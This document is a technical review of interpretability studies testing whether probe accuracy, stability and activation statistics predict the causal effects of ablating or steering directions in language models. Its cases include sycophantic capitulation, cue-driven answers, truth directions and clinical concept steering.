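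Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that "Probe quality, not statistical significance, predicts causal relevance." Three ablations are very little evidence for this, and their effects are not in the predicted order. Ablating the direction that failed the bar reduced flips by 2.1 points, while ablating the one that barely passed increased them by 1.4. The only result that fits the claim is that the direction with the highest AUROC also produced the largest reduction, which would happen by chance one time in three.

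Qwen 1.5B's direction may still have an effect, since its interval includes a reduction of 4.8 points, the estimate for Qwen 7B. The difference between the two reductions is 2.7 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −3 to 8. The evidence for a difference between Qwen 7B and Llama 8B is stronger. Their intervals overlap slightly, but the estimates differ by 6.2 points, with an approximate interval from 1 to 11. However, these two models differ in much more than AUROC, and their AUROCs come from only 75 and 84 questions.

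Another problem with the Llama ablation was that the software needed for interventions made the model fall into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% with the software used for the main behavioural results. The loops were equally common with and without ablation, so they shouldn't bias the comparison, but they do mean the model was not behaving normally.

Qwen 14B would have been a useful fourth case. Its direction passed the reproducibility test at 0.720. The study's plan required an ablation, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed it because of a spending limit. They predict that the ablation will have no effect.

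The paper treats the null result in Qwen 1.5B as a control for the result in Qwen 7B, but a result from a different model can't show what removing an arbitrary direction would do to Qwen 7B. Removing a random direction from Qwen 7B at every layer would have tested that. Without such a control, the 4.8-point reduction is promising evidence of a causal effect but does not establish that the effect is specific to this direction.

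### What the AUROC may be measuring

AUROC may also be a poor measure of probe quality here. The matched conversations always differ in the type of pushback, so the direction may partly detect the wording of the pushback. Aamir and Bin Adil found signs of this in the first layer's attention heads, which have combined token embeddings only once and can hardly represent a decision to give in. In Qwen 7B, 57% of these heads exceeded their own permutation thresholds, compared with 25% of heads in the middle third of the layers.

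Detecting the type of pushback would help predict flips only in models where some types cause more flips than others. To compare emotional with simple pushback, Aamir and Bin Adil divided the number of questions on which only emotional pushback caused a flip by the number on which only simple pushback did. This ratio was 0.31 in Qwen 7B and 0.30 in Qwen 14B, the two models with the highest AUROCs, and 0.86 in Llama 1B, which had the lowest. The ratio's distance from 1 on a logarithmic scale has a rank correlation with AUROC of 0.64 across all eight models, and 0.86 without the underpowered Qwen 0.5B. The AUROCs may therefore rise partly because pushback type becomes more informative, but eight models are too few to establish this.

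In Qwen 7B, the directions that Aamir and Bin Adil fitted within each of the four types of pushback all had positive cosines with one another, from 0.10 to 0.50. Some of these cosines are low, but they suggest that flipping has something in common across the four types, which is also evidence against a pure pushback detector.

Testing paraphrases showed that some behavioural results depend on wording. In an earlier study with one fixed sentence per type, Aamir and Bin Adil found that emotional pushback was much more effective than simple pushback in Llama 1B, with a ratio of 4.0. With five wordings of each type, the ratio fell to 0.86 and the difference disappeared. In Qwen 1.5B, simple pushback had been more effective than emotional pushback, and this pattern persisted with five wordings.

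Some paraphrases also changed what the models were responding to. The original sentences led models to abandon their answers in 0.9% of conversations. Three of the four new wordings raised this to between 25% and 30%, mainly because they no longer asked the model to reconsider. When told that its friends disagreed, for example, a model might reply that it had no friends. Such objections made up 50% to 99% of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model. Aamir and Bin Adil excluded all abandonments from the flips. Counting them would have raised the ratio in Qwen 1.5B from 0.41 to 1.47, reversing the comparison. The labels used to fit a capitulation direction also depend on whether abandonments count as flips.

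Their scan of attention heads shows a problem with the threshold itself. They tested up to 1,920 heads per model and used 200 shuffles to set two thresholds, both of which the best head had to beat. The first was the 95th percentile of the maximum across all heads, which accounts for searching over many heads. The second was the head's own mean plus two standard deviations. In Qwen 7B, the best head had an AUROC of 0.840 and beat the first threshold of 0.821, as did 11 other heads. It still failed the test because its own threshold was 0.924.

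In Qwen 7B, 150 heads had a head-by-head threshold higher than the maximum-based threshold for the best of all 784 heads, which should not normally happen. Aamir and Bin Adil attribute this to heavy-tailed null distributions. A long tail of low AUROCs would have this effect, because it inflates the standard deviation without producing high values. Only Qwen 3B passed both thresholds, by 0.006, with three heads in widely separated layers. Qwen 7B, Qwen 14B and Llama 8B also pass if only the maximum-based threshold is applied. Aamir and Bin Adil kept the original verdicts because they had fixed the rule in advance, but they recommend dropping the head-by-head threshold in future scans.

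### Recoverable information with almost no effect

*What Would Falsify It?* tested directions from which information can be recovered almost perfectly. Its multiple-choice questions begin with a cue, a sentence reporting that an expert chose a particular wrong option. With the cue, three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain the choice, the models rarely mentioned the expert. The study examined whether the computation that produces the explanation still depends on the cue.

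For each question, the study recorded activations under two cues that named different wrong options. It fitted directions for the change from one option to another on four fifths of the questions, then used them to predict the change in activations on the rest. The predictions explained 94% to 97% of the variance. Like a split-half test, this checks whether directions fitted on some questions match the changes on others, and these directions passed easily.

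Both interventions acted only on the last token before the model's answer. One removed the component along the direction, and the other replaced it with the value from the second cue. The study then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed at the start of the explanation, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as switching the cue itself.

Each intervention had two controls. One was a random direction that followed the covariance of the activations. The other was a direction fitted by the same procedure, but with scrambled option labels. To pass, the real direction needed a clear effect, and the 95% interval for the control's effect had to stay below half the real direction's effect.

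| Model | Variance explained | Effect of removal | Effect of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.938 | 0.0000 [−0.0029, 0.0030] | −0.0002 [−0.0007, 0.0003] |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.972 | −0.000009 [−0.000145, 0.000130] | 0.000116 [0.000008, 0.000224] |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.955 | 0.0028 [0.0022, 0.0035] | 0.0000 [−0.0003, 0.0003] |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.941 | −0.0006 [−0.0013, 0.0001] | 0.00047 [0.00020, 0.00075] |

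Even the largest effect was less than 0.3% of the effect of changing the cue. In Qwen3 8B, removing the control directions had 13 to 54 times the effect of removing the real direction, but these ratios mean little because the real direction's effect was almost zero. Removing the controls also removed 1.5 to 3.5 times as much of the activation as removing the real direction did.

The result for Llama 3B is more informative. Removing the cue direction had a clear effect, larger than that of the random controls for all three seeds. But directions from scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect with edits of similar size. If the study had used only random directions as controls, it would have reported a success. *SteerCheck* found that scrambled-label directions can retain part of the real direction. Measuring their cosines with the real direction would help show whether the effect is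 non-specific or the controls resemble the real direction.

The 1-billion-parameter Llama, which the study added later, was the only model to pass, and it passed for replacement but not for removal. However, its controls were much weaker interventions, since the real direction changed the activation about three times as much as the scrambled directions did and about twelve times as much as the random ones. Removal had looked effective in this model on the questions used to choose the layer, with an effect of 0.0018 and an interval above zero, but that effect did not replicate on the test questions, where the estimate was −0.0006.

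These small effects do not show that explanations ignore the cue, because the intervention removes only one component at one token and leaves the cue sentence in the prompt, where later tokens can attend to it directly. The design also changes two things at once, since the second cue names a different option and disagrees with the answer being explained. The experiment does show that accurate recovery of a variable is weak evidence about the effect of editing it. The behavioural results support the same conclusion, since the cue swayed Llama 1B's answers less than half as much as Llama 3B's (30 points compared with 64) but was almost equally recoverable in both.

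### Directions that changed answers

*Decodability is Not Causality* tested a truth direction in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The study estimated the direction with a published method that separates a statement's truth from whether it contains a negation. The direction had an AUROC of 0.98. Removing it at layer 20 changed 18.1% of the model's answers, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points over five samples of 600 statements. In related experiments on individual features, every output remained a valid "True" or "False".

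This effect is much larger than the one in Qwen 7B, but the controls were weak. The study compared removing the truth direction with removing sets of 16 random features from a sparse autoencoder, which changed 0.7% of answers. Most such features are inactive on any given input, so removing them subtracts almost nothing from the activation. A fairer control would have been to remove another direction that accounts for as much of the activation as the truth direction.

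A better comparison within the study suggests that the size of the edit did not determine how many answers changed. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the truth direction took away 13.9% of the activation's length and changed about 6% of answers, while removing 16 features tied to both the direction and the model's output took away only 5.7% and changed about 12%.

The effect may also have little to do with distinguishing true statements from false ones. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the second set of features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features apparently pushed the model towards "True" in general. Removing the full direction could have a similar effect if the average component along it is far from zero. Setting the component to its average instead would avoid this.

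The study chose this direction partly because it was stable. A logistic regression probe was about as accurate in training, at 98% to 100%, but its most heavily weighted features changed with the strength of regularisation, which limits the size of the weights. The top 30 features at the weakest and strongest settings had an overlap of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study therefore excluded the probe, although ablating both directions would have allowed a rare direct comparison of a stable and an unstable direction for the same concept.

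Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, report positive steering effects in all 11 of their Qwen and Gemma models, which have 4 to 30 billion parameters. They used hospital discharge summaries labelled with 17 broad disease categories. For each category, they averaged the sparse-autoencoder features of summaries inside it, subtracted the average for summaries outside it, and converted the difference back into a direction in activation space. They estimated directions and chose settings on half the summaries and reported effects on the other half.

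These directions passed several checks before any steering. In one medical model, directions from two separately trained autoencoders had an average cosine of 0.835, and the lowest of the 17 cosines was 0.784. Unlike a split-half test, this comparison tests whether the direction depends on the autoencoder. On questions written by patients, the Qwen models' directions kept 45% to 86% of their above-chance separation between categories, and none of 2,000 label shuffles did as well.

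Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested steering by asking each model to choose a note's category from lettered options and adding the direction for the correct category at the final token. The probability of the right letter rose by between 0.041 and 0.078 in the five Qwen models and by between 0.001 and 0.019 in the six Gemma models. The intervals for the two general-purpose Gemma models with 27 billion parameters include zero, so the claim that steering succeeded in every model relies, for those two, on the estimate being positive.

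Their four controls were random directions, directions for the wrong category, the output vector that most directly raises the right letter's probability, and directions built from permuted labels. The output vector did not reproduce the effect, and in one Qwen model its cosine with the category directions was only 0.003, so steering did more than promote a letter. The main text gives no figure for steering with permuted labels, the control that mattered most for Llama 3B in the cue experiment.

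The reported category-specific effect is the change in probability under the correct direction minus the change under random directions. In the pretrained 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the correct direction raised the probability by 0.006 and random directions lowered it by 0.035, so most of the 0.041 effect comes from the damage done by random directions. By this measure, nine of the 11 models have a positive effect, one has none and one has a slightly negative effect. Each average includes only three or four random draws. The researchers also chose the layer and strength that worked best for the correct direction, then used the same settings for random directions.

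The task appears to contain an error, because the prompt in the appendix pairs 11 of the 17 category names with the wrong diagnostic codes. For example, it lists the codes for respiratory disease as circulatory. This makes the unsteered accuracy hard to interpret, but it does not explain the gain, because the prompt was the same with and without steering.

Steering also helped when three of the models wrote free-text diagnoses. Across 1,624 notes per model, the correct direction added 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per hundred. Random directions did not help, and directions for the wrong category made the answers worse. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, a steering strength that had worked in a Qwen model changed only 13 answers, about the same as the 12 changed by a random direction. After Vaidyanathan and colleagues rescaled the strength to the size of Gemma's activations, steering changed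 the correctness of 118 answers and produced a net gain. Without rescaling, they could easily have concluded that the direction had no effect.

These results support a claim of control and leave open whether the models use the directions when they read a note unaided.

### Where successes and failures differ

| Study | Where the intervention acted | Hardest control with a reported result | Result |
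|---|---|---|---|
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Every layer | Ablation in a different model | Clear effect in one of three models |
| *What Would Falsify It?* | One token, at the layer where the cue was most recoverable | Scrambled labels, same procedure | Passed in one of four models, with unequal edits |
| *Decodability is Not Causality* | One layer, near the peak of probe accuracy | Sets of random features | 18.1% of answers changed |
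| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Final token, at the layer and strength that steered best | Random and wrong-category directions | Intervals above zero in nine of 11 models |

In these studies, strong evidence from stored activations did not distinguish the interventions that succeeded from those that failed. The cue directions predicted new activations almost perfectly but had the smallest effects. The capitulation direction in Qwen 7B was much less accurate, but intervening on it reduced flips by a quarter. None of the studies intervened on a large set of directions of varying stability in one model, so they cannot show how often interventions on stable directions succeed.

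The choice of layer probably explains some of the difference. The clinical categories were almost equally readable at every depth, but in one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model the range of steering effects was 0.022 near the most readable layer and 0.283 at some earlier layers. A study that chose its layer by readability, as *What Would Falsify It?* did, could have concluded that these directions had little effect. Choosing the layer by its effect is reasonable if the final test uses separate data, as it did here. Steering worked best in the second half of the Qwen models but much earlier in the Gemma models, so there is no general rule about depth.

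The choice of which token to edit also affects the result. The clinical and truth experiments edited activations shortly before the answer they measured. The cue experiment edited activations at an earlier token and measured the effect on a later explanation, with the original cue still in the prompt. That design should produce a smaller effect even if the model uses the cue.

The studies with positive results also used less demanding controls. Llama 3B's cue direction would have counted as a success if it had been compared only with random directions. The capitulation, truth and clinical directions might pass a comparison with scrambled labels at matched disturbance, but the reported results do not show that they do. Some of the apparent difference between successes and failures therefore comes from how strict each study's controls were.

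Comparisons within a study avoid many of these problems. Vaidyanathan and colleagues steered three models with an autoencoder-based direction and with the ordinary difference of means, using the same notes, layers and strengths. In one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the autoencoder direction raised the probability of the right letter by up to 0.038, while the difference of means had almost no effect at low strengths and was harmful at higher ones. They suggest that the difference of means includes components that accompany the category but don't help choose the answer. This would explain how a direction can be a consistent average of the data but steer poorly. They note that the result conflicts with *AXBENCH*, in which differences of means beat autoencoder features.

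*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) made a similar comparison with a graded family of directions that included the difference of means. In every model it tested, the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best steered it, which lay closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness and sentiment, this pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations in a sweep over layers. An accuracy threshold like the one in the capitulation study may still help screen out directions that contain little signal, but the most accurate direction for a concept will usually not be the best one for steering. The gap can be small, as it was for the concept "unknown" in the Qwen and Gemma models, where the probe direction steered almost as strongly as the difference of means.

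## Whether activation statistics predict steering success

The capitulation study passed a direction if its AUROC reached 0.70, so scores of 0.71 and 0.99 counted the same. A graded measurement might be more useful. If some statistic of the stored activations rose steadily with the effect of steering, researchers could use it to choose which concepts and layers to test with interventions. Two simple candidates are how consistently the individual pairs point in one direction, and how cleanly that direction separates positive from negative examples.

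### Directional agreement and separability

Directional agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference, d_i, and the mean difference, d:

agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(d_i, d)

If every pair difference has the same length L, agreement simplifies to ‖d‖/L, because the dot products d_i·d average ‖d‖². Agreement is then the fraction of the differences' length that remains after averaging.

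In the running example, a typical pair difference has length √26, or about 5.1, while the consistent part has length 1.

| Pairs in all | Split-half cosine | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Adding pairs raises the split-half cosine but not the agreement among pairs, because each pair is still just as noisy. With 2,000 pairs, the mean direction is nearly the same in both halves, but a typical pair's direction is about 79° away from it.

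Agreement is slightly higher with 20 pairs only because each pair is included in the mean it is compared with. Even with no real difference, this would produce agreement of about 1/√N, or 0.22 for 20 pairs and 0.06 for 250. Comparisons between datasets therefore need equal numbers of pairs.

Both columns depend on the same ratio, q = ‖μ‖²/tr(Σ), which is the squared length of the consistent difference relative to the noise in one pair. With many pairs, agreement is about √(q/(1 + q)). Rearranging the split-half formula gives

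q ≈ r / ((1 − r)m)

where r is the split-half cosine and m the number of pairs in each half. In the running example, q is 0.04 at every sample size. A split-half cosine reported with its sample size thus contains the same information as directional agreement, but a bare "pass" throws that information away.

The usual measure of separability is the discriminability index d′ (unrelated to the vector d), which uses the same scores as the AUROC:

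d′ = |mean positive score − mean negative score| / √((variance of positive scores + variance of negative scores)/2)

If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a d′ of 2 to 0.92. The capitulation study's AUROC threshold of 0.70 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74. Above a d′ of about 3, the AUROC is nearly 1 and can hardly rise, while d′ keeps growing with the gap between the groups.

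Agreement and d′ respond to different kinds of noise. Suppose the running example's noise is spread over 100 dimensions and comes equally from both members of each pair. Very little of it lies along the direction, so d′ is about 2.8 and the AUROC is 0.98, although agreement is only 0.20. If the topics of the pairs then add 10 units of variance along the direction, d′ falls to 0.31 and the AUROC to 0.59, but agreement stays at 0.20 because both members of a pair share their topic.

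### Thirty-six behaviours in one model

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested both statistics on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets of two-option questions. Each dataset covers one behaviour, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour, they computed a difference of means from layer-13 activations at the answer token, using 250 questions. They then steered the model on 500 other questions and measured how much the gap between the two answers' logits changed.

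On average, steering widened the gap in the intended direction, but on about a third of the questions it moved the gap the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and a direction with no consistent effect would be expected to score 50%.

Higher agreement and higher separability were both associated with larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports that these rank correlations were statistically significant. It also reports significant correlations between both statistics and a third outcome, steerability, which is the slope of the average logit gap as the steering multiplier goes from −1.5 to 1.5.

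The thesis reports that the typical pair difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Agreement is roughly the inverse of this ratio, so these figures imply agreement of about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

Stability checks would barely detect the contrast. With 250 pairs in each half, the split-half formula gives an expected cosine of about 0.99 at the first ratio and 0.94 at a ratio of four. Braun and colleagues found that vectors estimated from 200 to 500 samples had cosines above 0.99 with each other, which made drawing new samples redundant, but steering remained unreliable for many of the behaviours.

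Smaller samples are more informative. Braun compared vectors from subsets of the data with a reference vector from 500 samples. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 samples and 0.95 with 150. It rose faster in the more steerable datasets, as expected if they have a higher q. These cosines are inflated because the reference includes the subset. Even if the pairs had no consistent difference, a vector from 100 samples would have a cosine of about 0.45 with the reference. The running example would reach 0.92 by this method, compared with 0.80 between vectors from two separate sets of 100.

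### Longer vectors and larger effects

Part of the correlation between agreement and effect size may come from how the experiments set the dose. Braun added the mean difference itself, without scaling it to a common length, so the slope of the score against the multiplier is approximately

slope ≈ ‖d‖ (v·∇s)

where v is the unit direction and ∇s the gradient of the logit gap. Agreement is about ‖d‖/L, and Braun describes the pair lengths L as similar across datasets. A dataset with high agreement therefore has a longer steering vector. At the same multiplier, the most steerable datasets received a push about twice as long as the least steerable ones, which would produce a larger effect even if every direction were equally well aligned with the gradient.

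This objection applies less to the share of questions that move the wrong way, because for small pushes, lengthening the vector makes each change larger without reversing its sign. The correlation between agreement and this share is therefore the better evidence that agreement reflects something about the direction, not just the vector's length. Comparing all the behaviours at equal length, or at equal disturbance to unrelated prompts, would show how much of the remaining correlation is due to the strength of the push.

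Noise alone can produce low agreement. The running example is perfectly linear, since every pair equals one fixed direction plus random deviations, but its agreement is only 0.20. Braun instead interprets low agreement as a sign that a constant vector is too simple for the behaviour, which may need a non-linear intervention. Braun acknowledges that the thesis's evidence is correlational and that a coherent linear representation could cause both high agreement and successful steering.

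The thesis also projects the activations onto directions from logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that takes the groups' covariance into account. Positive and negative examples did not overlap along these directions, even for behaviours that steered badly. This separation is uninformative because the directions were fitted to the same activations, and a linear boundary can almost always separate 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, however they are labelled.

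### Raising agreement without better steering

Braun and colleagues also varied the prompts used to estimate the vectors. They tested seven prompt types, each containing one or more of the following: the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. All seven types steered in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly better than the rest.

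Prompts with instructions but no answer produced much more consistent pairs. Braun found that in most datasets, a vector from ten such pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full data. Chance overlap would account for a cosine of only about 0.14. The pairs are probably so consistent because all the positive prompts for a behaviour begin with one instruction and all the negative prompts with another. Including the answer slowed convergence, perhaps because the difference between the answer tokens changes sign from question to question.

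Vectors from the instruction prompts did not steer better, as they should have if agreement itself made steering work. However, every test question used the format of the answer-only prompts, which may have given vectors from those prompts an advantage. Agreement still clearly depends on the prompt format as well as the behaviour, so values from different formats cannot be compared.

Behaviours that steered well with one prompt type tended to steer well with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training prompts cannot fix poor reliability. But all seven types used the same model, layer and test questions, so the correlation could partly reflect how easily the answers to those questions shift under any intervention. The effects of different prompt types were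 much less alike on individual questions, and some were negatively correlated.

### Six models and four statistics

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the test to six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 series. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. They computed the vector and the statistics on half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half, at a range of layers.

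They compared four statistics. The first is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (tr(Σ⁺) + tr(Σ⁻))

Here μ is the estimated mean difference, and Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariances of the positive and negative activations. This is the counterpart of q for unpaired examples. The second statistic is directional agreement. Manifold capacity is higher when a linear boundary can still separate the two groups after a random projection to few dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the pair differences occupy.

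The table gives each statistic's correlation with steerability. The last two columns pool the models and remove the average effect of each layer or each dataset.

| Statistic | Pearson, range over models | Spearman, range over models | Spearman, layer effects removed | Spearman, dataset effects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
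| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

Removing layer effects leaves mainly the differences between datasets, and removing dataset effects leaves mainly those between layers. The two leading statistics are therefore better predictors of which concept will steer well than of which layer to steer it at. The result is also broader than Braun's, since it holds in three model families and for three kinds of dataset. However, it rests on fewer independent observations than data points, because each layer of a dataset counts separately even though neighbouring layers have similar activations.

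The Pearson correlation between intrinsic dimension and steerability was between 0.40 and 0.62 on the safety datasets, but between −0.29 and −0.07 on the persona datasets. Someone who had studied only safety questions might have mistakenly recommended intrinsic dimension as a general predictor of steerability.

The concern about dose applies here too, because Bhattarai and Alhanai also steered with the unscaled mean difference, whose squared length is the numerator of the SNR. When they checked the numerator and denominator separately on the persona datasets, the full ratio was generally the better predictor, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen as the only exception. This suggests that length is not the whole explanation, but it does not show how well the SNR would predict steering at equal doses.

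Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known feature direction plus many noise features to find out why the statistics work. Positive and negative examples differed only in their average amount of the known feature. Over 6,000 runs, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one. The SNR's correlation with the number of active noise features was −0.33, and the SNR was unrelated to how much the features overlapped. They take this as support for the idea that the SNR predicts steering because it tracks how well the estimate recovers the true direction.

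Sampling theory predicts most of that correlation. Each run used 400 pairs, and at a fixed sample size the cosine between the estimate and the true mean difference depends almost entirely on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). In the artificial data, the known feature is the only consistent difference between the groups, but a real dataset may contain a wrapper difference that raises the SNR just as much. Poor recovery of the mean difference also can't explain much of Braun's result. Even at a length ratio of four, a vector from 250 pairs should have a cosine of about 0.97 with the mean difference for that dataset. If such a vector steers badly, it is more likely that the mean difference has little effect on the answer, or affects different questions in opposite ways.

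Bhattarai and Alhanai state that their analyses are "correlative, not causal". They did not vary separation to test whether steerability changed with it, and they note that a third variable might cause both.

### Predicting the cost of steering a feature

The predictors so far all need labelled examples. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for one that needs only the weights of a sparse autoencoder. Each of the autoencoder's features has a decoder direction, the vector it contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds an activation. Researchers can steer a model along that direction.

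For each feature, Khan and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the nearest other direction, and the average over the nearest 50. They then steered with increasing coefficients, up to 20, and recorded the smallest one that raised the model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. Features in crowded neighbourhoods, where these cosines were high, usually needed smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between crowding and the required coefficient was −0.546 at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In the 2-billion-parameter version, it was −0.288 at layer 20 and −0.512 at layer 22, but it was not significant at layer 24. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the strongest correlation was −0.266.

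Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along a crowded direction also activates its neighbours, which helps when the neighbours promote the same behaviour. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbours of harder-to-steer features. If this explanation is right, crowding could also make steering less specific, but they did not measure side effects.

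The geometry ranked the features but did not predict how large a coefficient each one needed. In cross-validation, a regression on crowding and a third statistic, based on which features are active together, explained at most 7% of the variance in the logarithm of the coefficient. Before taking these measurements, the researchers had discarded features that did not change the model's output when set to a fixed value. The ranking therefore covers only features already known to have some effect, and it cannot show that a new feature has one.

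The relationship also did not hold in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Across all 113 features, more crowded features tended to be harder to steer, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. Among the 98 features that reached the threshold, the correlation was close to zero.

### Why individual inputs remain unpredictable

Citing a 2025 study by Bas and Novak, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* says that separability estimates do not consistently correlate with steering outcomes across settings and datasets. The paper attributes this to geometry: a space of d dimensions has room for at most d perpendicular directions, so if a model has more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap. Steering towards one concept then also changes others.

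For each input, the theory defines an axis as the difference between an output that expresses the target concept and the current output. A steering vector has a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part may strengthen the target concept or its competitors, depending on its direction. Many mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis, so the axis and the steering vector together do not determine which one it strengthens. The theory predicts that steerability can be measured on average but not for a single input.

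The paper tested this prediction on 100 concepts. For each pair of inputs with the same target concept, it compared the cosine between their axes with the difference between the steering strengths at which the concept first appeared. At layer 9 of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlation was −0.034 and not significant, so inputs with similar axes did not respond more similarly to steering.

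This null result concerns individual inputs, so it does not contradict correlations across whole datasets. Braun's data show both patterns. Even among the six most steerable behaviours, steering moved between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. The theoretical argument also covers only predictions from the axis and the steering vector. Researchers who can run the model, and so aren't limited to stored activations, can compute the gradient of the score for a particular input, which does predict the effect of a small push.

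### Ranking candidates and certifying a direction

Within one model and one prompt format, the evidence supports using agreement or the SNR to decide which concepts to try first. If the values are roughly normal, the SNR's rank correlation of 0.72 after removing layer effects means it would pick the more steerable of two randomly chosen datasets about 76% of the time. Crowding would pick the better of two features to steer about 69% of the time in Khan and colleagues' best case and 59% of the time in Llama. These odds are useful to someone with dozens of candidates and a limited budget, because a wrong choice leads to only one extra experiment.

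Activation statistics are a poor basis for certifying a single direction. In the pooled data, the SNR had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which accounts for about 58% of the variance. A typical prediction error would still be about two thirds of the ordinary spread between datasets. A wrapper could also produce an unusually high SNR. The outcome measured in these correlations is also a weaker standard than causal effectiveness, because neither Braun nor Bhattarai and Alhanai subtracted the effect of random or scrambled vectors of the same length.

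Certifying a direction from activation statistics would also require a threshold that means the same thing across datasets. Such a threshold could easily fail, since Braun's instruction prompts made the pairs far more consistent without improving steering.
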